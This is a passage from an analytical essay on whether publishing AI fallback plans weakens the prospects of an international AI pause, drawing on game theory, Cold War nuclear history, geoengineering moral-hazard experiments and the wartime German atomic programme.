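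Research institutes have no data centres to switch off, so their plans mainly show what some experts expect. A foreign analyst may still suspect that officials are using an institute to test reactions to an idea, especially if the authors recently left government or are about to join it. A post on an internet forum is the weakest evidence of national intentions, and a foreign ministry would be foolish to treat it as a clue to policy, though the post's author may influence other researchers through the expectation effect.

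### Outsiders who talk to two governments

Everyone may know that a safety plan's author has no power to decide anything. Baliga and Sjöström showed in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) that such a person can still push two governments into conflict with only a public message.

In their model, governments A and B each choose a hawkish or a dovish action, which here can stand for racing and pausing. As in their earlier model of arms races, each government knows its own cost, c, but not its rival's. The table shows one government's payoffs.

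| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Government races | −c | µ − c |
| Government pauses | −d | 0 |

µ is the benefit of racing alone, and d is the loss from pausing while the rival races. When a government thinks its rival will race, it has more reason to race if d is larger than µ, and more reason to back down if µ is larger.

Before A and B choose whether to race or pause, an outsider in A's country who knows A's true cost says something in public. Everyone knows whether the outsider is a "provocateur", who wants A to race, or a "pacifist", who wants A to pause. Both types want B to pause.

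When d is larger, only the provocateur has any influence. The provocateur speaks out only when A is wavering, meaning that A would pause if nobody said anything but would race if it expected B to. B correctly infers from the provocation that A will race, so B races too, unless its costs are so high that it would never race. A races because it expects this.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that µ is 2, d is 6, and each government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Without a provocateur, each government races a third of the time, and both pause 44 per cent of the time. A provocateur provokes about 10 per cent of the time, after which A always races and B races 60 per cent of the time. Even when the provocateur stays quiet, B's chance of racing rises from 33 to 35 per cent, because B can infer from the silence that A isn't one of the waverers, who would probably have paused.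 Baliga and Sjöström compare this silence to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Overall, the chance that both pause drops from 44 to 36 per cent.

A pacifist can't influence B in this game. Everyone knows the pacifist would always say whatever was most likely to calm B, so B learns nothing from what the pacifist says.

The roles reverse when µ is larger than d. A provocateur is now powerless, but a pacifist can persuade a wavering A to back down by, in effect, announcing that A will do so. Baliga and Sjöström call this a peace rally and give Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as an example. But B also hears the announcement and becomes bolder. If µ and d swap values in the example, A's chance of racing falls from 43 to 36 per cent, while B's rises from 43 to 46. In general, the pacifist may make peace more or less likely.

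So hawkish messages raise the risk of conflict when each side answers toughness with toughness, while dovish ones can embolden a rival when toughness would have made it back down. People who worry about AI fallback plans assume the first situation. But in that situation the danger comes from messages sent by someone who wants a race, and most people who write fallback plans would prefer a pause. If Beijing knew that, the model gives no reason to think their plans would provoke it.

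The model assumes that everyone knows the speaker's aims, but Beijing may not. It therefore doesn't cover cases where foreign readers mistake a worried researcher for a hawk. It also assumes that the speaker knows what A's leaders really want, which few people at think tanks do, so it fits a plan by a president's former adviser better than one by an academic. Baliga and Sjöström found that the effect of provocateurs without this knowledge was ambiguous. A provocation might backfire by leading B to race while A still pauses, and it was more likely to work when tension was already high.

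Baliga and Sjöström make two other observations that matter for published plans. First, provocateurs gain power when a rival can't tell their actions from those of national leaders. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of American naval patrols that officials sent into the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 to provoke an attack. The North Vietnamese probably couldn't tell who had approved the patrols. Second, a leader who ignores a provocation may look weak at home. If the political reward for a tough response is large enough, the model has no peaceful outcome, even when both governments can see what the provocateur is doing.

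### Shelters and evacuation plans

Even civil defence, such as shelters and evacuation routes, can look threatening between nuclear powers, because they deter each other by threatening each other's cities. A state that could protect its people, whether with shelters or missile defence, would have less to fear from a war and could make threats more freely. Jervis therefore classed city shelters, like highly accurate warheads, as mainly offensive, and stronger missile silos as purely defensive.

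In the 1970s the Soviet Union had shelters for officials and essential workers, and plans to evacuate the rest of the urban population. Some American analysts, including Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, thought these preparations might let the country survive a nuclear war well enough to threaten one. But the CIA concluded in 1978 that civil defence could save many Soviet lives but would not make Soviet leaders more willing to risk nuclear attack.

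They were arguing about Soviet intentions, which intelligence analysts had seldom examined directly. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, American judgements about those intentions were "more often assumed" than explicit. Later in 1978 a Pentagon review concluded that the Soviets seriously planned to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) contrasts this conclusion with post-Cold War studies suggesting that Soviet military leaders had no working definition of victory and little confidence that their country would survive.

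If those studies are right, the Americans who feared Soviet civil defence misread an expensive signal. The expense was good evidence that Moscow took nuclear war seriously, but a government that dreads a war has as much reason to build shelters as one that plans to start it.

The United States then had a similar argument about its own plans. President Carter's Directive 41 had made civil defence part of the strategic balance, and an official memorandum published by the National Security Archive lists it alongside directives on targeting, mobilization and keeping the government running under attack. A reader in Moscow could easily have seen the whole list as preparation to fight a war, even if each directive looked prudent by itself.

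In the early 1980s the Federal Emergency Management Agency worked on plans for "crisis relocation", which meant moving people from likely targets to small towns in the days before an attack. In 1982 the Reagan administration asked Congress for about $4.2 billion over seven years. Supporters argued that if the Soviet Union could evacuate its cities in a crisis and the United States couldn't, the Soviets could dictate terms. Critics thought evacuating American cities might convince the Soviets that the United States was about to attack, and that the plans encouraged people to see nuclear war as survivable. Several local governments refused to take part, Congress provided much less than the administration wanted, and the agency dropped the idea within a few years.

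This was mostly an argument among Americans, so it is weak evidence of how Moscow read the plans. It does suggest that writing a plan sends a very different signal from carrying it out. Until a relocation plan is carried out, everyone stays at home, and a rival can watch for people starting to leave. Similarly, a plan for governments to take over AI laboratories if talks fail is less alarming than soldiers arriving at the laboratories during the talks.

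### The secret plan that leaked

On 25 July 1980 President Carter signed *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, 1980), a fallback plan in case nuclear deterrence failed. The directive presented it as a way of maintaining deterrence. Carter's advisers worried that existing war plans offered a president little except enormous attacks. The directive called for smaller and more flexible options, aimed first at Soviet forces and command posts, and for the ability to find new targets during a war. Some of its drafters imagined a nuclear war that might last for weeks.

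The directive was top secret, and Carter sent copies only to the vice president and the defence secretary. The *Boston Globe* reported on it nine days after he signed it. According to the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie learned about it from the newspapers.

The Press' *U.S. nuclear policy ‘insane’* (1980) reported that Tass, the Soviet news agency, called the strategy insane and a threat to strike first at Soviet bases. Tass also dismissed the idea that it was new, claiming that President Truman had threatened limited nuclear strikes in 1952. In September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that the strategy had made war more likely, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Gromyko lashes U.S. ‘blackmail’*.

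Gromyko said the same in private. When he met Muskie on 25 September, he complained of a "cult of war" in the United States and said Moscow could only conclude that Washington was preparing a first strike. He asked, on behalf of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, for an answer from Carter himself. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Memorandum of Conversation* records that Muskie called the question legitimate but denied that the United States wanted the ability to strike first. He said that the change was evolutionary, and that Washington did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited but needed a flexible doctrine in case somebody else did. Carter wrote "Predictable propaganda" on his copy of the record.

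It is hard to know whether Carter was right. In early 1984, Ronald Reagan was still asking whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were "huffing and puffing" for effect, according to talking points published by the National Security Archive. Gromyko's private complaint to Muskie is better evidence of real fear than a Tass article, but he also had reasons to exaggerate in private. At that meeting, the two men agreed to open talks in Geneva the next month on limiting nuclear weapons, so even if the directive frightened Moscow, it didn't stop Moscow from negotiating. The directive's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which had already badly damaged relations.

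The reasoning behind the directive is more troubling. Its drafters believed, partly because of Soviet military writings, that the Soviets thought they could win a nuclear war. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, thought they were giving these writings too much weight. He pointed out that someone in Moscow who read American military writing could just as easily conclude that Americans believed in limited nuclear war. Each side risked treating the other's contingency planning as a statement of intent and writing its own plans in response. Soviet analysts also made mistakes. The CIA found that the Soviet General Staff's view of why NATO might start a nuclear war differed significantly, in some ways, from what Western governments planned and intended.

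Secrecy didn't prevent any of this, and in some ways made things worse. When the story broke, the State Department couldn't explain a document it had never seen. Early reports exaggerated the change by implying that older plans had aimed mainly at cities. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, publicly described the strategy as "not new", while Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, privately called it "fundamentally different" and wanted public credit for it. David Gompert, a State Department official, wondered whether Moscow would have reacted differently if the government had announced the policy responsibly. The National Security Archive notes that Brown's public annual reports had already named the target categories that censors were still blacking out decades later.

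The press did not learn about one part of the directive, an option to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before any Soviet warhead had landed. White House staff had called this "operationally a very dangerous thing". This one case shows that a government can't rely on secrecy, but it can't show how often secrecy works, because leaks are memorable and nobody can count the plans that never leaked.

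There are also options between publishing a plan and hiding it. Trager cites Shuhei Kurizaki's work on how states sometimes make threats privately to avoid stirring up public opinion in the country they are threatening. A government could also tell its rival about a fallback plan privately, before the rival learns of it from journalists. A research institute could show a draft to Chinese colleagues and ask how people in Beijing would interpret it.

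### How much does a rival learn?

Defenders of fallback plans reply that competent governments plan for failure and their rivals know it, so finding out that a plan exists should change very little.

The more common fallback plans are among governments willing to pause, the less Beijing can infer from learning that Washington has one. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that Washington will race whatever China does. If 95 per cent of governments that would race regardless would have a fallback plan, and 90 per cent of governments willing to pause would have one too, learning of the plan raises Beijing's estimate only to 31 per cent. But if just half of the governments willing to pause would have one, the estimate rises to 45 per cent. Beijing's confidence in American restraint would then fall from 70 to 55 per cent, below the two-thirds trust threshold in the first example of the previous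 section.

The reply works best for governments' general planning. Moscow must have assumed before 1980 that the Pentagon had nuclear options short of all-out war, and Tass said as much. But other governments can still learn something from a document's details, its author's rank, or the decision to publicize it. Gromyko objected less to the existence of a plan than to Americans getting used to the idea of nuclear war. Jervis had argued two years earlier that other countries took many of their ideas about nuclear superiority from the American debate. He also argued that American officials could weaken the case for limited nuclear war just by saying consistently that it was mad.

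A rival that already assumes the worst may find a plan reassuring. In November 1983 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, publicly admitted that his country couldn't tell a NATO exercise from a real attack, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018). A government in that position has more to fear from guessing at a rival's plans than from reading them. If Chinese officials already expect the United States to race for superintelligence, an American plan that describes when the laboratories would stop, and how China could check, would be more reassuring than no plan.

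## Does a better fallback weaken the motive to agree?

A fallback plan can lead a government to race by making a race less frightening, even if nobody's forecast changes. This is moral hazard, as when someone who buys fire insurance has a little less reason to replace the old wiring, though they don't expect a fire any more than before. Moral hazard doesn't require readers to become more pessimistic about an agreement, as the expectation effect does, or a rival to notice the plan, as the signalling effect does.

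The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where the insurer pays for losses that the insured person could have prevented. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls the term a misnomer when people neglect one way of dealing with a problem because they have heard of another, and prefers "crowding out". Both can happen in an AI race, and both weaken the motive to agree. Moral hazard arises when a company keeps the profits from racing while the public pays for the emergency response. Crowding out arises when a government races because new safety methods have made racing less dangerous. That government may bear the whole risk itself, and it may even be right to race.

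### Which outcome does the plan improve?

In the first payoff table, a joint pause was worth 10 to each side, racing alone 8, a joint race 4 and pausing alone 0. A player therefore needed to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself. Suppose engineers find better ways to keep AI systems under control while both sides race, and the value of a joint race rises from 4 to 6. The player would now need to be at least 6 / (2 + 6), or three-quarters, sure.

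A player who is 70 per cent confident that its rival will pause used to pause too, because pausing was worth 7 and racing 6.8. The better fallback raises the value of racing to 7.4, so the player now races even though its confidence hasn't changed. If the rival reasons the same way, they each get 6 from a safer race when they could have had 10 from a pause. Only players whose confidence lies between two thirds and three quarters switch from pausing to racing. More trusting players still pause, and less trusting ones would have raced anyway and are now better off if their rival races too.

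The engineers could instead have worked on protecting a country that pauses and gets cheated, for example by hardening its power grid against attacks by a rival's AI, or by keeping chips and staff ready so that it could restart quickly. If this raises the value of pausing alone from 0 to 3, the threshold falls to one third, as it did for a government that could resume development after catching its rival cheating. A player who is 60 per cent confident that the other will pause used to race, but now does better by pausing, which yields 7.2 against 6.4 for racing. Because the threshold is below one half, a joint pause is also more likely to survive the small doubts that can otherwise spread between governments.

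Most real measures affect several outcomes at once. A method for controlling dangerous AI, for example, works whether or not the rival is racing, so it makes both racing alone and a joint race more attractive. The table shows how various changes to the original payoffs affect the threshold.

| What the fallback does | New payoffs | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 67% |
| Makes a joint race safer | d = 6 | 75% |
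| Makes racing safer whatever the rival does | c = 9, d = 5 | 83% |
| Protects a player who pauses alone | b = 3 | 33% |
| Makes racing safer and protects a lone pauser | b = 3, c = 9, d = 5 | 67% |
| Makes winning alone better than a joint pause | c = 12 | None: always race |

A plan of the last kind might explain how a country could keep control of superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. Such a plan turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

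A fallback helps agreement if it reduces the harm from being cheated, and hinders agreement if it reduces the harm from racing. So even in a game this simple, there is no general answer to whether preparing for failure encourages it.

It can be hard to tell which outcome a measure improves. Amodei, for example, expects carefully built AI to provide defences. If those defences need the most capable systems, a country that pauses may not be able to build them. They would then make a joint race safer but do little for a country whose rival cheats during a pause. Defences that run on older AI, or need no AI, would do more to encourage agreement even if they worked less well.

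Moral hazard can also set off the expectation effect. If both governments have the same safety methods, both thresholds rise, and each has reason to think the other is less likely to pause.

### How much lost hope is a safer race worth?

A fallback that makes a pause less likely can still make the world safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent in a race and 5 per cent in a pause, and that the chance of a pause is 30 per cent. The total risk is then 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 40, or 29.5 per cent.

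A modest fallback cuts the risk in a race to 35 per cent. If the chance of a pause stays the same, total risk falls from 29.5 to 26 per cent. But each one-point drop in the chance of a pause adds 0.3 points of risk, so a drop of about 11.7 points cancels the benefit. A much better fallback, which cuts the risk in a race to 25 per cent, is worth having even if it makes a pause impossible, because total risk would still fall from 29.5 to 25 per cent.

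In general, if q is the chance of a pause without the plan, s the risk under a pause, and r and r′ the risks in a race without and with the plan, the largest drop worth accepting is

(1 − q)(r − r′) / (r′ − s).

When the answer is larger than q, the plan pays even if it ends all hope of a pause.

Whether a fallback does more good than harm depends heavily on how likely a pause was to begin with. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent sees a total risk of 36.5 per cent, and should want even the modest fallback, even if it removed any chance of a pause. Someone who puts it at 60 per cent sees a total risk of 19 per cent, and should reject the same fallback if it lowers the chance of a pause by more than 6.7 percentage points. So two people can agree about how well a plan would work and how much it would discourage negotiators, and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

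A single plan probably wouldn't change any of these numbers by several points. For small changes from the original numbers, lowering the risk in a race by one point makes up for lowering the chance of a pause by about two points.

That exchange rate looks favourable to fallbacks, but it assumes that developers follow the plan. Any discouragement starts as soon as people read the plan, whereas the fallback reduces risk only if developers follow it. If there is only an even chance that they will, the modest fallback cuts the expected risk in a race to 37.5 per cent, and it stops being worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a pause by more than 5.4 percentage points.

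Developers may also respond to better safeguards by taking more risks. Suppose that safeguards would cut the risk in a race from 40 to 25 per cent if companies changed nothing else. If companies use them to justify releasing more dangerous systems sooner, the risk might fall only to 35 per cent. A plan that had seemed worthwhile however much it lowered the chance of a pause would then raise the overall risk if it lowered that chance by 12 points. But safety methods would still be useful after a pause, when development resumed. If the modest fallback also cut the risk under a pause from 5 to 3 per cent, it could lower the chance of a pause by up to 12.8 points without raising the overall risk.

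### What people do when they hear about solar geoengineering

The closest measurements of such effects come from climate policy. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most often by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. It would be fast and cheap but would leave the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Like an AI fallback plan, it would limit the damage if countries fail to cooperate. Critics have long worried that merely discussing it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

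Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this worry by giving 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each offset cost €1 and cancelled 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, and people who had also read about spraying particles bought 4.59. A third group read extra material about climate change, to control for the length of the text, and bought 4.22.

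These differences were small enough to be chance. After Merk et al. adjusted for people's attitudes and backgrounds, reading about the technique raised purchases by 0.77 offsets, which was unlikely to be chance. Participants who thought the technique would work didn't buy fewer offsets, even though they had the best excuse to. Merk et al. think some people bought more because they disliked the technique and hoped that lower emissions would make it unnecessary.

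An American experiment found something similar. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 adults how they would vote on a carbon tax costing the average person about $10 a month. Support was 68.7 per cent among people who had read about geoengineering and 65.5 per cent among those who had not. If reading about it had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six. After statistical adjustments, the gap was 3.5 points and less likely to have arisen by chance. It came from people with egalitarian or communitarian views, while support hardly differed among those who favoured hierarchy or individualism.

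Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, pointed out a problem with the adjustments in both experiments. Some of the adjustments were for attitudes that people reported after reading about geoengineering. If the reading had changed their answers, adjusting for them could create a false effect or hide a real one.

Antoan and colleagues avoided this by asking such questions beforehand, and registered their analysis before collecting the data. They surveyed 2,509 Americans about eight policies for cutting emissions. A balanced description of geoengineering had no clear effect on average support, whether or not people also read a message in favour of cutting emissions. Reading both raised support by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. But people who read only about geoengineering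 became more worried about global warming, and the description made people less confident that technology could solve the problem without emissions cuts.

So the evidence that reading about geoengineering makes ordinary people more willing to cut emissions is weaker than the earlier headlines suggest, but there is little sign that a balanced description makes them less willing. An overly optimistic description can make them less willing. Antoan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Raimi and others in which support for cutting emissions fell after people read that geoengineering would leave little else to do. A more moderate description had no such effect. For AI, this suggests that describing the dangers a fallback would leave in place is less likely to make readers complacent than presenting the fallback as a solution.

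### When leaders expect complacency

People who decide whether to use a fallback may worry too much about how others will react. In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) describe an online game that they designed to make moral hazard as likely as possible. Four "citizens" had 100 tokens each, worth one cent apiece, and would lose everything in a simulated disaster unless they contributed 160 tokens between them. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could use geoengineering at no cost. Geoengineering had a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent chance of preventing the disaster by itself, and only the policymaker knew which.

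The citizens contributed about the same whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering, so using it could only have helped. Even so, many policymakers held it back when its chance of success was low, apparently because they feared that citizens would stop contributing. Ninety-nine per cent of policymakers used it at a 90 per cent chance of success, but only 39 per cent did at a 10 per cent chance.

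In a second version, Andrews and colleagues did not tell half the citizens the possible chances of success, so these citizens could imagine that geoengineering was almost certain to work. They also added groups that were not told about geoengineering at all. Citizens gave about 50 tokens in every condition, and only slightly fewer if they had been told about it.

Critics who want authors to withhold fallback plans could be making the policymakers' mistake. But the game tested whether citizens would relax when relaxing was against their interests. If policymakers always used geoengineering, it would succeed half the time on average, so a citizen who gave nothing in a group that missed its target would expect to keep 50 tokens. One who gave a fair share of 40 in a successful group would keep 60. The citizens had good reason to go on contributing, and they did. The game did not test the case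 of a government whose trust threshold rises from two thirds to three quarters, which may have good reason to stop cooperating.

### When the fallback works well

A player's reasons to cooperate depend on how good the fallback is. In *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) ran a group game that varied how much the fallback, geoengineering, reduced climate damage and how certain that reduction was. Players generally cooperated more on cutting emissions when geoengineering was available, but they made smaller cuts as it became more effective and more predictable.

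Players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to cut emissions less, and those it would harm cut emissions more to reduce the need for it. The game is closer to the position of governments than a survey is, because the players had conflicting interests and geoengineering changed what each of them could expect to gain or lose. The results also suggest that the reassuring surveys may not apply to a fallback that people expect to work. A crude plan for controlling dangerous AI may frighten its readers into supporting a pause, but a good plan may not have that effect because it gives them less to fear.

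A harmful fallback can push countries towards agreement. Suppose one country's geoengineering would damage its neighbour's harvests. The neighbour then has a reason to cut emissions now, so that the other country has no need for geoengineering. Cherry and colleagues cite two 2012 game-theory papers, by Adam Millard-Ball and Johannes Urpelainen, as showing that a credible threat of future geoengineering could lead self-interested countries to cut emissions more and form meaningful agreements.

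Countries might also develop ways to cancel out each other's geoengineering. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) reviews models of this. In the simplest, by Andy Parker and colleagues, one country wants to cool the planet but doesn't start because it knows another would undo the cooling. In a more detailed model by Heyen and others, countries that want very different temperatures may end up in an expensive contest of cooling and warming. The prospect of that contest sometimes leads them to sign a moratorium, but the moratorium isn't always better for them than letting one country have its way.

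Heyen and Tavoni also describe a laboratory test by Abatayo and colleagues. On average, players who could cancel one another's efforts did work against each other. They also overshot and undershot badly because they couldn't predict what the others would do. Groups of six wasted more than pairs did.

The AI counterpart would be a plan to sabotage or weaken a rival's most dangerous systems. If such a plan cut the value of racing alone from 8 to 6 in the first payoff table, the trust threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. The laboratory test is a reason not to count on this effect, because people who can undo each other's work don't reliably foresee the waste and avoid it.

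Climate adaptation means preparing for a warmer world with measures such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops. It once attracted the same suspicion that AI fallback plans do now. In the early 1990s many environmentalists thought that talking about adaptation meant giving up on cutting emissions, and Al Gore called it a kind of laziness. In 2007 Roger Pielke and colleagues still saw a need to argue in *Nature* for lifting what they called the taboo on adaptation. In 2015 governments included both adaptation and emissions pledges in the Paris Agreement. This shows that the two can coexist, but not whether the pledges would have been stronger without adaptation.

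Models of climate treaties give one reason adaptation might help. Usually, when some countries cut emissions, the others suffer less damage and have less reason to cut their own, which makes treaties hard to sustain. Basak Bayramoglu, Michael Finus and Jean-François Jacques found in 2018 that adaptation could reverse this. When others cut emissions, a country needs fewer sea walls. With fewer walls, each further tonne of carbon does it more harm, so it has more reason to cut its own emissions too. If this effect is strong enough, more countries join the treaty and they cut emissions further. The result depends on countries adjusting their defences as the threat changes. A country that has already built its walls can't get the money back, and much the same is true of a government that has already spent heavily on preparing for an AI race.

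### Do backup plans make people try less?

Psychologists have looked for moral hazard in people pursuing a goal with no rival. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, asked students to unscramble sentences for a free snack. Some students first had to think of other ways to find free food on campus in case they failed. They unscrambled 4.21 sentences on average, compared with 4.48 for students without a backup plan.

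Shin and Milkman repeated the experiment three times with different people and prizes.

| Participants | Prize | Sentences with a backup plan | Sentences without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 students | Snack | 4.21 | 4.48 |
| 119 people online | Skipping a five-minute task | 6.67 | 7.23 |
| 368 people online | Skipping a five-minute task | 6.80 | 7.14 |
| 134 people at a university laboratory | $1 | 2.38 | 3.32 |

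The drop in performance ranged from 5 to 28 per cent. Extra comparison groups made it less likely that the drop came from merely hearing about easy ways to save five minutes, or from brainstorming about how to spend them. People who did either performed about as well as those who went straight to the task. In the experiment with the dollar prize, people with a backup plan reported wanting the money less, which accounted for about a third of the difference in performance.

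A small test in the same paper separates moral hazard from the expectation effect. Shin and Milkman gave 121 other people the same preparation, then asked how likely they thought they were to win. Making a backup plan had no clear effect on their answers. So people who made backup plans seem to have tried less hard without becoming more pessimistic, though with about 40 people in each group, the test could have missed a moderate change.

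Several of the main differences were also only just statistically significant. Four results in the same direction are better evidence than one, but a larger replication by another team would make the effect much easier to trust. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Backup Plans Backfire* describes a theory by Christopher Napolitano and Alexandra Freund in which a backup plan can be either a safety net that supports someone's efforts or an unnecessary burden that makes them less persistent.

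Shin and Milkman distinguish a backup plan, which aims at a different and usually less desirable goal, from a second way of reaching the original goal. In another study, they found that a second way made people more committed, while a backup plan made them want the original goal less. If talks between the United States and China fail, a plan for companies to slow down voluntarily is a second way to achieve restraint, while a plan for surviving a race at full speed is a backup. The research therefore gives more reason to worry that the survival plan would weaken the motive to agree.

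Shin and Milkman expect backup plans to do the most harm when success depends on effort, and less when it depends on luck or skill. Negotiating a pause takes a lot of effort, but the result also depends on elections, accidents and the other side. Shin and Milkman also suspect that plans people make for themselves weaken motivation more than plans made by others. If so, a foreign ministry that drafts its own plan for failed talks is more likely to lose motivation to reach a deal than one that reads a research institute's plan.

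### From students and citizens to states and companies

Unlike a student solving a puzzle, a government can give the fallback to one team and the negotiations to another, and the negotiators may never think about the fallback. It also has analysts who can work out what a plan would change, so it is less likely to ease off negotiating by mistake, but more likely to do so when that serves its interests.

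The climate surveys measured things participants could do alone, such as buying an offset or supporting a tax. But an AI pause does much less good, and may be dangerous, if the rival doesn't pause too. None of the surveys tested whether a fallback made people more willing to sign an agreement that someone else might break. They therefore provide little evidence about plans that protect a country if its rival cheats, and those are the plans for which the case for fallbacks is strongest.

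Public dislike of geoengineering also limits the comparison. Spraying sulphur into the sky strikes many people as drastic, so learning that scientists are considering it can make climate change seem worse. Many AI fallback measures sound much more ordinary, such as better monitoring, stronger computer security and emergency shutdown procedures, which people expect responsible companies to have anyway. Reading about these measures might not alarm people enough to provoke the backlash that may have offset complacency in the climate experiments.

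Companies also have money at stake. Merk et al. noted that their results did not show whether policymakers and interest groups would cut back their efforts. *Solar Climate Intervention*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized defenders of geoengineering research for focusing on individuals and neglecting political effects. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* expects vested interests to use geoengineering as another excuse to do too little about emissions. An AI company that opposes a pause can use promising safety research as a similar excuse, whatever the researchers intended.

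Research can also remove such excuses. In the debate over ocean iron fertilization, a proposal to make plankton absorb more carbon, critics feared that field tests would create moral hazard. More than a dozen tests then raised doubts about whether fertilization worked and concerns about its side effects, according to *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Policymakers and funders turned to other methods. Research on controlling AI could have the same effect if it showed that control methods fail against more capable systems. But the iron tests reduced moral hazard because their results were disappointing, and successful tests might have increased it.

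The experiments are least informative about how a promising result affects political decisions. A company that wants to avoid a pause may only need to convince a few officials that its safeguards will work soon, rather than convince the public that they work now. In that case, a survey of several thousand citizens would show no change.

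## What happened when a race was assumed and the rival was not racing?

The history of the arms race gives some idea of what a government does when it thinks a rival is about to overtake it, which surveys and laboratory games can't show. Historians now know a good deal about what each side believed and what the other was really doing.

Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risks, drew a warning for AI from this history in 2022. He argued that well-meaning American experts had twice become convinced that they were racing a totalitarian enemy, first to the atomic bomb and then to long-range missiles. Both times they helped push their government into a "sprint" when the enemy had decided not to sprint. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, presents a more cautious version of the argument, in which not every sprint is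 a mistake.

Belfield's argument covers mistaken beliefs in a race from any source, while the charge against fallback plans covers only those caused by published plans. If a government believes in a race because of secret intelligence, or because the belief wins votes, asking researchers not to publish would not change that belief.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that physicists might soon be able to build an extremely powerful bomb. The letter ended with a few lines of evidence that Germany was interested too. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked with a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments (Einstein, 1939). Einstein and his co-author, the physicist Leo Szilárd, also wanted Roosevelt to know that the United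 States lacked good uranium ore, and they wanted him to appoint someone to deal with the scientists and to help pay for their work (Library of Congress, 2020).

They were right to suspect Germany. The German army began a uranium research programme in September 1939. But according to the historian Walker's *Nazis and the Bomb*, army officials asked their scientists in the winter of 1941–42 when they could expect a weapon. The scientists answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and would not be ready soon. The army decided to keep the work at laboratory scale. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea of a German bomb to June 1942, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg told a military delegation of his doubts. Two months later, the United States formally set up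 the Manhattan Project to build its own bomb.

The two countries' spending shows how little of a race there was after that. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket and perhaps 10 million marks on nuclear research during the whole war, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). Popp, de Klerk and Reed think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had started an all-out project by about mid-1940, and even then with a small chance of success. Walker thinks the German scientists did what they could with their resources, while Popp and his co-authors think they never properly understood how a bomb would work. Neither side believes Germany seriously tried to build one.

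The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was not racing to build a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, but they said little about it, and the Americans did not accept what they said. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American mission to investigate the German programme, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger".

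But he couldn't have known in 1939, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. If failing to answer a real German bomb would have been ten times as bad as building an American one needlessly (an invented ratio), building made sense whenever the chance of a German bomb was above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. A physicist who put the chance at 20 per cent in 1939 would have been right to want an American project, even though no German bomb ever came. Belfield largely accepts this, and the Bulletin article calls the scientists "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942. By the end of 1944, when the chance had fallen to almost nothing, the same reasoning no longer supported the project.

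Almost everyone on the Manhattan Project kept working after Germany had given up on building a bomb. One exception was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined so that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos, the project's main weapons laboratory, insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving.

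In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes the project's goal gradually changing from deterring Germany to striking first. By 1945 the project could continue without the belief in a race that had started it.

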